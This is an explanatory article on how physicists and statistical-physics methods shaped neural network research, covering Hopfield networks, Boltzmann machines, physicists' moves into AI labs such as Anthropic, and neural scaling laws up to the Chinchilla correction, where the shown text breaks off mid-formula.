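# Physicists and physics-style methods in AI interpretability and deep learning theory

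## What physicists brought to the study of neural networks

Artificial neural networks, the computer programs behind today's chatbots, translation systems and image generators, learn tasks from examples. Physicists have studied them since the 1980s, when some early networks turned out to obey the same equations as magnetic materials. Many more physicists have entered the field since about 2016, and several people with physics training now lead AI companies or groups that work on AI safety. Physicists brought concepts from statistical physics, which explains how large collections of atoms or molecules behave, and a preference for simple models and numerical predictions.

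### Networks, loss and training

A neural network consists of many simple units connected to each other, most commonly arranged in layers. To compute a unit's value, the program multiplies the value of each unit in the layer below by the strength of its connection, adds the products, and applies a simple function to the total, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. The connection strengths, or weights, make up most of the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine the output for each input. A large language model can have more than a trillion parameters (Davour, 2024, *They used physics to find patterns in information*).

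Training sets these numbers by starting from random values and adjusting them to lower the loss, which measures how wrong the network's outputs are. A language model predicts the next word of a text, and its usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The training program averages the loss over a batch of examples, calculates which direction to change each parameter to reduce that average, moves all the parameters a small step that way, and repeats with a new batch. If θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss and η for the step size, one step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ). The procedure is called stochastic gradient descent because each batch is a random sample, which makes the steps noisy.

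Developers choose a neural network's design, data, loss and update rule, but not the procedure that the trained network ends up using. Two networks with the same loss may rely on different cues in the data and give different answers to an input absent from both training sets. This matters for alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what their designers and users intend. In the lecture slides *Trends in ML/AI*, Ganguli asks how to align AI systems with human values, and then asks what those systems are actually doing.

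Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory would also help governments, which will find it hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly. They also expect theory to support mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a trained network's behavior by the features and circuits inside it. Researchers can record every weight and every step of training, an unusual advantage, but the interactions are too complex for them to make sense of. Simon and colleagues also aim to provide foundations for safety work, though it is still an open question whether a mature theory would make AI systems safer.

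### The vocabulary of statistical physics

A physical system's energy is a number that depends on its state. A ball in a bowl has the least energy at the bottom, and friction brings it to rest there. Physicists use the Ising model as a toy model of magnets, meaning one deliberately simplified to isolate a single phenomenon. Each atom in the model has a spin that points up (+1) or down (−1), and two neighboring spins have lower energy when they point the same way.

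Temperature measures how strongly random motion disturbs this order. Molecules move faster in a hot gas than in a cold one, and spins in hot iron flip more often into higher-energy states. At a given temperature, matter settles into the state with the lowest free energy, F = E − TS, where E is the energy, T the temperature, and S the entropy, which grows with the number of microscopic arrangements that look the same from outside. Ice has lower energy than liquid water, but the liquid's molecules can be arranged in far more ways. Water freezes below 0 °C because the difference in energy outweighs the entropy term, which grows with temperature until it is large enough to melt ice above 0 °C.

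Melting is a phase transition, an abrupt change in collective behavior as some control quantity varies. The change is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system. Physicists look for an order parameter to tell one phase from another. In iron this is the magnetization, the average direction of the spins. It is zero above about 770 °C, where up and down spins cancel, and nonzero below that temperature.

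Calculating such a transition from the interactions of all the spins is usually impossible. Mean-field theory replaces the many influences on one spin with their average effect. For a magnet in which every spin interacts equally with every other, the magnetization m then satisfies a single equation, which in suitable units is m = tanh(m/T), where tanh is an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1. Above T = 1 the only solution is m = 0. Below T = 1 two more solutions appear, one positive and one negative, which are about ±0.71 at T = 0.8. For this magnet the answer becomes exact as the number of spins grows. For a flat square grid, where each spin has only four neighbors, the averaging ignores fluctuations that matter, and mean-field theory puts the transition at a temperature of 4 in units of the coupling strength, while the exact value is about 2.27.

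An effective theory keeps only the quantities that matter at the chosen scale. Engineers calculate how water flows through a pipe from the water's density, viscosity and pressure, without tracking its molecules. The renormalization group is a procedure for finding such theories. For a magnet modeled as a grid of spins, physicists divide the grid into blocks of three by three spins, replace each block with a single spin that follows the majority, work out how the new spins interact, and repeat. The grid becomes more disordered with each round if the magnet is above its transition temperature, and more ordered if it is below. Exactly at the transition temperature, the grid looks statistically the same after every round.

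Repeated averaging also erases most differences between materials, which explains universality, the identical large-scale behavior of systems with different microscopic details. As water approaches its critical point, the temperature and pressure at which liquid and vapor become indistinguishable, the difference between their densities shrinks to zero in proportion to the distance from the critical temperature raised to a power of about 0.33. The magnetization of magnets whose spins can point only up or down shrinks to zero with the same power.

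### Hopfield's memory

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, used the energy function of a magnet to build a memory that could retrieve a whole item from a fragment. In his example, one author's name and the year are enough to retrieve a full bibliographic reference, even if the name is misspelled. Physical systems that settle into stable states do something like this. Each stored item is like the bottom of a valley, and a fragment places the system on the slope, from which it settles into the complete item.

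The original network had units with values 0 and 1. Later work mostly uses −1 and +1, and in that form the energy is

E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

where sᵢ is the value of unit i, wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j, and the sum runs over all pairs of different units. The factor ½ corrects for counting each pair twice. This is the energy of an Ising model in which any two spins may interact, with strengths that the designer chooses.

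Recall updates one unit at a time. The program adds up the unit's inputs, hᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ sⱼ, and sets the unit to +1 if the sum is positive and to −1 if it is negative. The part of the energy that involves unit i is −sᵢhᵢ, so flipping sᵢ to match the sign of hᵢ always lowers the energy. Because the network has finitely many states, it must eventually stop changing. The argument requires symmetric weights, wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ.

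To store a pattern with values ξᵢ, the weight between units i and j is set to wᵢⱼ = ξᵢξⱼ, which is positive if the two units agree in the pattern and negative if they differ. For several patterns, the weight is the sum of these products, usually divided by the number of units N. For example, a network of four units might store the single pattern (+1, +1, −1, −1) and start with the first unit flipped.

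| Unit | Stored value | Starting value | Sum of inputs at the start | Value the rule assigns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −1 | +3 | +1 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Only the first unit changes, regardless of the order in which the program visits the units. In the starting state, three of the six pairs satisfy their weights and three violate them, so the energy is 0. After the flip, all six are satisfied and the energy is −6. The mirror image (−1, −1, +1, +1) also has energy −6, because reversing every unit leaves all the products unchanged. A start with two wrong units, such as (−1, −1, −1, −1), is equally far from the pattern and its mirror image, and the update order decides which one the network reaches.

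When the network stores many patterns, their valleys begin to interfere. Suppose the network is in one of p stored patterns. Leaving out the division by N, the input to each unit is a correct signal of size N plus noise from the other patterns, which is a sum of about pN random terms of +1 or −1 and has a typical size of √(pN). The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore roughly √(N/p), so the number of patterns can grow in proportion to the number of units. Hopfield made the equivalent estimate for his own units and calculated that, with 10 patterns in 100 units, a stored pattern had a 40 percent chance of being perfectly stable. His simulation gave 60 percent. He put the practical limit at about 0.15 patterns per unit.

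Three physicists in Israel, Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky, then derived the limit in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks* (1985) by letting N go to infinity while keeping the ratio of patterns to units fixed. Their order parameter for recall was the overlap m, the average agreement between the network's state and a stored pattern. For a fixed, finite number of patterns, m obeys the magnet's equation, m = tanh(m/T). When the number of patterns grows with N, the equation must also include noise from the other patterns. At zero temperature, a solution with nonzero overlap exists only below about 0.138 patterns per unit. Just below that limit, m is still 0.967, so only about 1.5 percent of the units are wrong.

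The figure of 0.138 allows for those errors. For recall with no wrong units, a network of N units must store fewer than N/(2 ln N) patterns, or about 72 instead of 138 when N is 1,000. The patterns must also be random. In Hopfield's simulations with 100 units, two memories that differed in only 10 units often merged. Amit and colleagues calculated the 0.138 limit with the simplest form of the replica method, a technique for averaging over random patterns that then had no rigorous proof. They noted that a fuller version might raise the limit slightly.

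They found a second threshold at about 0.051 patterns per unit. Above it, the lowest-energy states are disordered and resemble none of the stored patterns. The network can still recall a pattern if it starts near one, because it settles into a nearby energy minimum and high energy barriers keep it there.

### The Boltzmann machine

A Hopfield network stores patterns chosen by its designer. In *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985) kept Hopfield's energy function and added temperature, which gave them a network that finds regularities in its examples. Each unit takes the value 0 or 1 and turns on with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ΔE/T)), where T is the temperature and ΔE is how much lower the network's energy is with the unit on than with it off. At zero temperature this is Hopfield's deterministic rule. At higher temperatures the network sometimes moves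 to a state of higher energy, which lets it escape shallow local minima.

If it runs long enough, the network reaches equilibrium, and the probability of a state v then depends on its energy alone:

P(v) = e^(−E(v)/T) / Z

where Z is the sum of the same exponential over all states, so that the probabilities add up to one. The formula is the Boltzmann distribution, after the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who used it for gases. A state whose energy is lower by 1 is about 2.7 times as probable at T = 1 and about 55 times as probable at T = 0.25.

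During training, the data determine the values of the visible units but not those of the hidden units. Ackley and colleagues explained why hidden units are needed using an example with three visible units, of which an even number must be on. In the four permitted states, any two units are on together exactly as often as they would be by chance, so weights between pairs of visible units cannot express the rule, but a hidden unit connected to all three can.

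Learning compares two averages. In the first phase the program fixes the visible units to training examples, lets the hidden units reach equilibrium, and measures how often units i and j are on together. In the second it lets the whole network run freely and measures the same thing. Each weight then changes in proportion to the difference:

Δwᵢⱼ = ε(⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩ with data − ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩ running freely)

where ε sets the step size. A larger weight lowers the energy of all the states in which both units are on, including states that never occur in the data, and the second average corrects for those. Every weight needs information only from its own two units, although the change improves the fit of the whole network.

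Ackley and colleagues called their algorithm very slow. Hinton (2007), in *Boltzmann Machines*, explained that this was because large networks take a long time to reach equilibrium and the difference between two sampled averages is noisy. The restricted Boltzmann machine, which Paul Smolensky introduced in 1986, allows connections only between visible and hidden units. Once the visible values are known, the hidden units no longer depend on one another, so the program can sample them all in one step. A shortcut replaces the free run with a brief reconstruction. The program updates the hidden units from an example, then the visible units from the hidden ones, then the hidden units again.

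In 2006 Hinton and colleagues stacked restricted Boltzmann machines to give deep networks a better starting point for training. Newer designs have since displaced these machines, and *Nobel Prize in Physics for Artificial Intelligence*, an article in *Physics in Canada*, describes both them and Hopfield networks as outdated.

### What carries over to modern networks

The analogy with physics outlasted these machines, but it now applies to the weights rather than the units. In a Hopfield network, the units change to lower the energy while the weights stay fixed, whereas training a modern network changes the weights to lower the loss. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) matches loss to energy, parameters to spins, and the noise of stochastic gradient descent to temperature. A broad, flat valley in the loss corresponds to a high-entropy state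 because it contains many nearly equivalent parameter settings.

They also warn against taking the table literally. The loss depends on the data and may change with the training procedure, and the noise is stronger in some directions than in others. Training need not settle into a Boltzmann distribution. Results that physicists derived for systems in equilibrium therefore need to be tested separately before anyone applies them to a trained network.

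### Habits of work, and who has them

Physicists also brought general research habits. One is to measure simple regularities before anyone can explain them, which physicists call phenomenology. Kepler described planetary orbits decades before Newton derived them from gravity, and Simon and colleagues place neural scaling laws, formulas that relate loss to size, data or computation, in the same class. Another habit is to build the simplest model that still shows an effect, such as the Ising model of magnetism. Physicists also take a quantity to infinity or zero when that makes a problem solvable, as Amit and colleagues did with the number of units, N. And they estimate orders of magnitude before calculating exactly. For example, the signal-to-noise argument for memory takes a few lines and gets the dependence on N right.

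The last habit is to look for behavior that does not depend on detail. Hopfield's example was sound, which needs collisions between molecules but hardly depends on the exact force between them. He tested whether his own model depended on such details by keeping only the sign of each weight. The network still worked as a memory, though it could hold about a third fewer patterns at a given error rate.

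All of these habits discard information, and sometimes that information matters. For example, in one much-studied limit of infinitely wide networks, the internal features hardly change during training, whereas in real networks they often do.

Using the methods of physics is also different from holding a degree in it. Hopfield was a physicist, though he wrote the 1982 paper as a professor of chemistry and biology. Hinton had studied experimental psychology and artificial intelligence, but his work on the Boltzmann machine used statistical physics for both the energy function and the learning rule. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) cited the similarity between neural networks and models of magnetism when it gave both men the Nobel Prize in Physics. The reverse is also common. Someone with a doctorate in string theory may spend years at an AI company doing software or management work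 that doesn't draw on physics. Hopfield's own definition of physics, quoted in *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* on a personal website, is based on how a person works and allows any subject matter.

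## How physicists moved into AI laboratories and safety research

Some physicists went straight from string theory or quantum gravity to an AI company, some spent years in biology or neuroscience first, and others took up AI while keeping a university post. The founders of Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, have described their moves in many interviews.

### The founders of Anthropic

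Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, studied physics as an undergraduate because he wanted to understand the universe. In *Improving AI* (2023), a conversation with the investor Anjney Midha, he recalls becoming interested in AI near the end of his degree, when he read the futurist Ray Kurzweil. The AI methods of the time did not excite him, so he chose neuroscience, because a brain was the closest thing to an intelligence he could study. *这届AI大佬，都是学物理的* (roughly, "This generation of AI leaders all studied physics"), published by the Chinese technology site TMTPost in 2026, dates the change to spring 2007. Amodei was then a physics doctoral student at Princeton, and a conversation with the neuroscientist Michael Berry turned him toward biophysics. He joined Berry's laboratory, which studied how nerve cells in the retina process images, and built an electrode array to record many cells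 at once because the laboratory had nothing suitable. After his doctorate he worked on cancer detection at Stanford.

In 2012 the neural network AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and Amodei concluded that AI had started to work. He took his first AI job in late 2014, about seven years after leaving mainstream physics, helping the Chinese company Baidu build a speech recognizer. He moved to Google Brain within a year and to OpenAI in 2016, and founded Anthropic with six colleagues in 2021.

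Jared Kaplan stayed in physics much longer. He spent 15 years as an academic theorist, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Jared Kaplan, PhD*, and wrote his Harvard thesis on holography, the idea that a theory of gravity in some region can be equivalent to a theory without gravity on the region's boundary. TMTPost reports that after years of work on particle physics, cosmology and string theory he grew frustrated with their slow progress, while friends kept telling him that AI was becoming important. He began spending part of his time on machine learning in early 2018, later worked on the language model GPT-3 at OpenAI, and is now Anthropic's chief science officer.

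Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote his doctoral thesis at Stanford on quantum gravity and holography and joined OpenAI in 2018. His reasons for moving into AI are less well documented. In January 2020 he, Kaplan, Amodei and other colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*.

### Leaving fundamental physics

Shunyu Yao moved from physics to AI at the start of his career. (An AI researcher at Tencent has the same name in Roman letters.) Yao studied physics at Tsinghua University in Beijing and earned a doctorate in theoretical physics at Stanford. He had been a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley for two weeks, by TMTPost's account, when he left for Anthropic, where he started on 1 October 2024.

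In *My infant year as an AI researcher* (2025), Yao writes that he wanted a field with more chances for young people. Theoretical physics had been running out of experiments for years, which made it hard to judge whether a result mattered or to settle a disagreement. He also considered quantum computing, but thought its progress depended mainly on experimental hardware. AI reminded him of seventeenth-century research on gases and heat, when Boyle's law related a gas's pressure to its volume before anyone knew what heat was.

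Misha Laskin, who took his doctorate in theoretical physics at the University of Chicago, had a similar complaint. He had become an expert in a very narrow area, and even if his research succeeded, he might wait decades to find out whether it mattered. Then in March 2016 he saw the program AlphaGo play the Go champion Lee Sedol. He dropped everything to learn deep learning, first at Berkeley and later at Google DeepMind. AlphaGo also drew another physicist, Jiang Xu, into AI. Xu felt he had come to physics about a century too late, after physicists had found most of the simple laws.

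These complaints apply more to fundamental theory than to physics as a whole, since physicists who study materials or ultracold atoms have plenty of experiments to explain. The shortage of academic jobs affects more of the discipline. Physics departments train far more doctoral students and postdocs than they can hire as professors, and many people work several temporary contracts before they get a permanent post or give up.

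AI researchers get answers sooner. Yao told an interviewer that he could check an idea numerically, for example by training a model. At Anthropic, he also enjoyed seeing his research improve the company's best models almost immediately.

Surya Ganguli moved into AI through academia rather than a company. He trained in string theory, turned to neuroscience and then to the theory of neural networks, and became a professor at Stanford.

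### Pay and computing power

Companies also pay more than universities, and the difference has grown. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publication records to US Census employment data and followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. The working paper, which the National Bureau of Economic Research circulated before peer review, gives these earnings for the 99th percentile:

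| AI researchers in | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | $595,000 | $1,940,000 |
| Universities | $301,000 | $392,000 |

The figures are in 2015 dollars, so the gap grew about fivefold after inflation. Three years after the move, researchers who left a university for industry earned 63 percent more than comparable people who had moved between universities. They also published about 64 percent fewer papers a year. Among scientists of all fields, the same move raised earnings by 23 percent.

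None of this shows how many of the people who moved were physicists. Akcigit and colleagues classified researchers by the field in which they had published most, regardless of their degrees. A string theorist with thirty papers on black holes and five on language models would therefore not count as an AI researcher, even after years at an AI company. The data also end in 2021, the year Anthropic started.

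Reporting from 2026 is more recent but less systematic. In July the Italian site TuttoTech summarized an *Atlantic* article that found more than 80 current and former professors at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Anthropic had hired a theoretical physicist from the University of Maryland, and OpenAI had hired specialists in black holes and string theory. TuttoTech's summary attributes such moves to pay, computing power and cuts in public research funding. Universities cannot match the companies' computing resources, which some experiments on large models require.

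The summary does not include the number of physicists among the 80, or show whether physics professors leave at a higher rate than mathematics or economics professors. A count of professors also excludes people who left earlier in their careers, as McCandlish, Yao and Laskin did. Kaplan, Yao and Laskin said they moved because of slow progress and a wish for impact. Pay may also have mattered, but people are less likely to volunteer that reason.

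### What laboratories say about hiring physicists

TMTPost reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, said in an interview that two thirds of about 15 early employees had physics doctorates. She reportedly also described an internal "Physicist Pipeline", through which the company recruited people with strong quantitative skills and trained them in machine learning. TMTPost does not name the interview, and the original has not been found.

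Two thirds of 15 is ten people. Midha counted four founders with a physics background out of seven, so if the 15 included the founders, at least six of the other eight must have had physics doctorates. That is possible for a company that hired from its founders' circle of friends. Daniela Amodei described the early staff differently in Sixth Street's *A Conversation with Daniela Amodei, Co-Founder and President of Anthropic* in January 2026. She remembered being struck by how many disciplines people came from, and mentioned political scientists, ethicists, biologists and her own degree in literature. Ten physicists would have left only five places for everyone else, but the two descriptions may refer to different moments in the company's growth.

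In the August 2023 podcast interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why so many people at Anthropic were physicists. Amodei made an offhand estimate that there might be 30 or 40 of them, but did not say how many people the company employed. A month later Midha spoke of Anthropic growing past 100 employees, so physicists were probably a minority by then.

Any such count depends on who qualifies as a physicist. Amodei included himself among the physicists who founded the company. But in the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), he described his graduate work as neuroscience. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* (2024), he said he knew much less physics than some of his colleagues.

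He gave Patel two explanations for the number. Physicists learn quickly, and most of those Anthropic hired were soon contributing to machine learning. The founders also knew many physicists and could recruit them directly. He told Midha that a newcomer to biology needs years to learn what others already know, whereas AI was young and changing so fast that talented generalists could outperform people with long experience. He added that Anthropic had statistics showing that hiring physicists worked, but he did not give any.

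Other employers have looked for physicists. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies how to make AI systems safe, is especially interested in applicants from theoretical physics, mathematics and computer science. TMTPost reports that the founder of a Chinese internet company made a point of interviewing physics graduates for AI jobs in 2026.

### Does physics training itself help?

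Some skills clearly carry over. Rough estimation and simple modeling help when a single training run costs millions of dollars. People who have run large simulations know how to tell whether a long computation is converging, save its state, and restart it after a failure. Kaplan said physics had taught him to look for the largest trends and describe them as precisely as possible.

Physicists who join AI laboratories have much to learn, and much of what they know about physics is of no use there. Code written for one research paper may only have to work for its author, but an engineering team needs code that colleagues can test, change and run on thousands of chips. Comparing models requires statistics that many theorists have seldom used, such as checking whether a small difference between two test scores could be due to chance. Jiang taught himself Python and machine learning, partly from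 Andrew Ng's free online course, and worked on open-source projects before he got his first AI job. Anthropic has run introductory classes on transformers, the type of network behind most language models, for staff from other backgrounds.

It is much harder to show that physicists do better than other people of similar ability. Doctoral programs at Princeton, Harvard and Stanford admit students already very good at mathematics, and AI companies then choose among their graduates. Those graduates might have done just as well after a doctorate in mathematics or electrical engineering. Their success inside a company isn't enough to show that physics training helped, because if Anthropic hires everyone to the same standard, the physicists it hires should perform about as well as their colleagues either way.

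Amodei's explanations fit this account. When Patel asked which ways of thinking, such as effective theory, had carried over from physics, Amodei talked about how quickly physicists learn and whom the founders knew. In his conversation with Midha, he called physicists a pool of raw talent without much experience in the field. Both answers treat a physics doctorate mainly as a sign of ability. He also tied physicists' advantage to machine learning being a young field that did not yet have much depth. If that is right, the advantage should shrink as newcomers have more to learn.

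A better test would compare physicists with other recruits who scored equally on the same entry tasks, and have reviewers judge both groups' later work without knowing their degrees. It would also have to include physicists who tried AI and left, since they are absent from interviews with successful founders.

Several of the most influential people in the field never trained as physicists. Chris Olah, a founder of Anthropic and of mechanistic interpretability, has no university degree. Neel Nanda, who helped popularize the subject, studied mathematics. Amodei credits computer scientists with strengthening his belief in larger models. Ilya Sutskever, a former student of Hinton's, told Amodei that networks simply want to learn, and Alec Radford's first GPT model persuaded him that they should be trained on language. Physics training is evidently not necessary for this work, though it may make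 some of it easier.

### Safety research and more capable models

Many of these physicists went to AI companies to make models more capable. Yao says he worked on improving Anthropic's most advanced models, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4.5. He joined Google DeepMind on 29 September 2025. He attributed about 40 percent of his decision to leave Anthropic to its public statements about China and kept most of the other reasons private. At Google DeepMind, Laskin worked on reward models that score the Gemini models' answers during training.

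Kaplan has worked on both capabilities and safety. He helped build GPT-3 and the programming model Codex, and later helped develop Constitutional AI, a method that trains a model to follow written principles. He and Anthropic's other founders left OpenAI over concerns about its direction and AI safety, according to the Hertz Foundation's *Balancing AI Innovation and Safety*. Anthropic still set out to build large models of its own. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Daniela Amodei described capability research as a central pillar with safety research wrapped around it.

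The founders argued that some safety problems appear only in large models. Dario Amodei gave three-digit addition as an example of a sudden change. A model with five billion parameters always got it wrong, while one with 100 billion was right 70 to 80 percent of the time, even though the loss had improved smoothly with size. He thought a dangerous ability might appear in the same way, and that researchers should therefore practice on models that already show such jumps.

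The same work can also speed up the development of more powerful systems. Amodei told Midha that interpretability findings often suggest ways to make models better or more efficient. When Patel asked whether Anthropic was drawing people into AI who might later leave to start their own projects, Amodei accepted this as a side effect of building frontier models. He said many physicists would have entered AI anyway, just as an earlier generation went into finance, but some would not have. A physicist who joins a laboratory because of safety concerns may therefore add to the competition that worries them.

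Others work on safety without building large models. Jesse Hoogland moved from theoretical physics to singular learning theory, which relates what a network learns to the shape of the loss around its solutions. He applies the theory to alignment. Mike Winer is a physics postdoc at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and is affiliated with the Alignment Research Center. A statistical physicist he invited to the center describes its research in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*. The center gave the visitor small problems that suited a background in statistical physics, and much of the daily work was solving combinatorics problems at a whiteboard.

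The center aims to estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic without waiting for it to happen. Testing a model on a million random inputs can show that failures are rarer than about one in a million. That is not enough for a system that billions of people use for years, and nobody could run the 10³⁰ tests needed to rule out rarer failures directly. Researchers might instead find that a catastrophe requires three conditions. If these are independent and each has a probability below 10⁻¹⁰, the probability of all three together is below 10⁻³⁰.

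Amodei doubted that safety research of this kind, mostly theoretical and separate from AI development, had achieved much. The center would reply that testing alone cannot measure such small probabilities. But its calculation depends heavily on the three conditions being independent. If a single flaw in the model can trigger all three at once, the probability of catastrophe could be close to 10⁻¹⁰, which is 10²⁰ times higher than if they were independent.

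## Scaling laws and the decision to build larger models at OpenAI and Anthropic

At OpenAI, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured neural scaling laws in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They correctly found that loss falls smoothly as models, data and computation grow, and their results helped the company decide how large to make GPT-3. But their rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more data was wrong. Other researchers corrected it two years later and explained the mistake two years after that.

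### Power laws before 2020

Theorists had predicted power laws for learning since the early 1990s. Haim Sompolinsky, who had helped derive the storage limit of Hopfield's network, and several others used statistical mechanics to calculate how a network's error on new examples should fall as the number of training examples, m, grows. Most of these calculations gave an error proportional to m^(−0.5) or m^(−1).

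Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu measured the exponent for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained models on subsets of each dataset, starting with about 0.1 percent and roughly doubling the size each time, and searched for the best model at every size. The experiments took the equivalent of about 50 years on one graphics processor. The errors followed power laws, but with exponents between −0.07 and −0.35. Ten times as much data cuts the error by 68 percent with an exponent of −0.5, but by only 15 percent with −0.07. Better network designs lowered the error curve without making it steeper.

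Michele Banko and Eric Brill had plotted similar curves in 2001 for a language task, using up to a billion words of training text. In 2016 Dario Amodei and his colleagues at Baidu reported that the error of their speech recognizer, Deep Speech 2, fell as a power law in the amount of training data.

At OpenAI, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, studied how many examples a training batch should contain. A larger batch lets more chips work in parallel and gives a better estimate of the gradient, the direction in which the loss changes fastest. Beyond some size the estimate is already good, and extra examples add little. They estimated that size by comparing noise with signal:

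B_noise ≈ tr(Σ)/|G|²

where |G|² is the squared length of the average gradient and tr(Σ) is the total variance of the gradient from one example to the next. A step with batch size B then makes a fraction 1/(1 + B_noise/B) of the best possible progress. That is 9 percent when B is a tenth of the noise scale, 50 percent when the two are equal, and 91 percent when B is ten times larger.

Over a whole training run, the number of steps S and the number of examples E satisfy

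(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

where S_min and E_min are the fewest steps and the fewest examples that can reach a given loss. At the critical batch size, E_min/S_min, training takes twice the minimum of each. McCandlish and colleagues called several of their assumptions unfounded. Even so, across eight tasks the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to the right order of magnitude, from tens of thousands of images for image recognition to millions of game moments for the video game Dota 2.

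### The 2020 fits

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Three formulas fitted the results:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³/N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³/D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸/C)^0.050

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, and C is the compute in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day. The first two formulas apply when nothing else limits the model, and the last applies when the model is the best size for the available compute.

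| What grows | Cut in loss from doubling it | Cut in loss from ten times as much | Growth needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 5% | 16% | about 9,000 times |
| Data | 6% | 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Computation | 3% | 11% | about 1,000,000 times |

A model with a loss of 3 gives the correct next token a typical probability of about 1 in 20, and cutting the loss by 5 percent raises that to about 1 in 17. Each doubling of model size gains little, but the gains continued at the same rate across six orders of magnitude. The network's shape had little effect on the loss, even when the ratio of width to depth changed 40-fold at a fixed number of parameters.

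To combine size and data in one formula, Kaplan and colleagues reasoned as physicists often do. A change of vocabulary should only rescale the loss, much as a change of units rescales a length. The formula should reduce to L(N) when data are unlimited and to L(D) when parameters are. They also assumed that for large D it could be expanded in whole powers of 1/D, because sampling noise usually shrinks that way. This led them to

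L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D)

where α_N and α_D are the exponents for parameters and data, and N_c and D_c are fitted constants. They described the assumption about powers of 1/D as speculative, and relied mainly on the good fit.

The fits also gave a rule for dividing a fixed amount of computation between model size and data. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6ND operations, because each parameter needs a multiplication and an addition for every token, and calculating the gradient takes about four more operations. With C fixed, a larger model must train on fewer tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the data as C^0.27. By this rule, a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.4 times larger and train it on only 1.9 times as many tokens, mostly by using larger batches. Training should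 stop while the loss is still about 10 percent above where it would eventually settle. They calculated that this would reach the same loss as the usual practice of training to within about 2 percent, with a model 2.7 times larger and 65 percent less computation.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" noted that its formulas could not all hold indefinitely. Because the recommended amount of training data grew slowly as computation increased, the loss predicted from computation would eventually fall below the minimum predicted from the amount of data. The two predictions crossed at roughly 10,000 petaflop-days of computation, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, with an uncertainty of about a factor of ten in either direction.

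### GPT-3 and the bet on scale

OpenAI's GPT-3 followed in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as the largest model in the scaling study, and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By the formula C = 6ND, its training took about 3,600 petaflop-days of compute, within a factor of three of the point where the formulas were predicted to conflict. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) says that the scaling law influenced the choice of size. The fitted rule gives several hundred billion parameters for that compute budget, so OpenAI did not follow it exactly.

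The 2020 paper stated that "Big models may be more important than big data." Four of its ten authors, Kaplan, McCandlish, Tom Brown and Amodei, were among those who left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that the scaling laws helped justify training GPT-3, an effort that members of its founding team had led. Amodei told *Fortune* in 2023 that, after GPT-2 and GPT-3, his group at OpenAI had come to believe that models would keep improving with more computation, almost without end, and that they would also need work on alignment.

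These are recollections by people whose decision to scale had succeeded, and the belief in scale predated the formulas. Sutskever and Radford, neither of them a physicist, had already helped persuade Amodei. The fitted formulas let researchers estimate the gain from a training run before paying for it.

Physicists did not discover the power laws or design the transformer, which came from Google. Jonathan Rosenfeld and colleagues had already put model size and data into one formula in 2019, as Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged, and Rosenfeld's doctoral thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), presents a law of this kind. Kaplan and McCandlish led a study that covered a far wider range of language models, while colleagues including Brown, Radford and Scott Gray built the software for training them. The two physicists' most distinctive contribution was to derive a rule for spending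 money from the curves, though this rule needed correcting.

### The Chinchilla correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise at DeepMind with more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the exponent for model size in three ways:

- They trained models of each size for four different lengths of time and picked out the one with the lowest loss at each level of computation. The exponent was 0.50.
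- They fixed nine budgets and varied the model size within each. The loss formed a valley, and the size at the bottom grew with an exponent of 0.49.
- They fitted a formula to all the final losses, which gave 0.46.

The formula was

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

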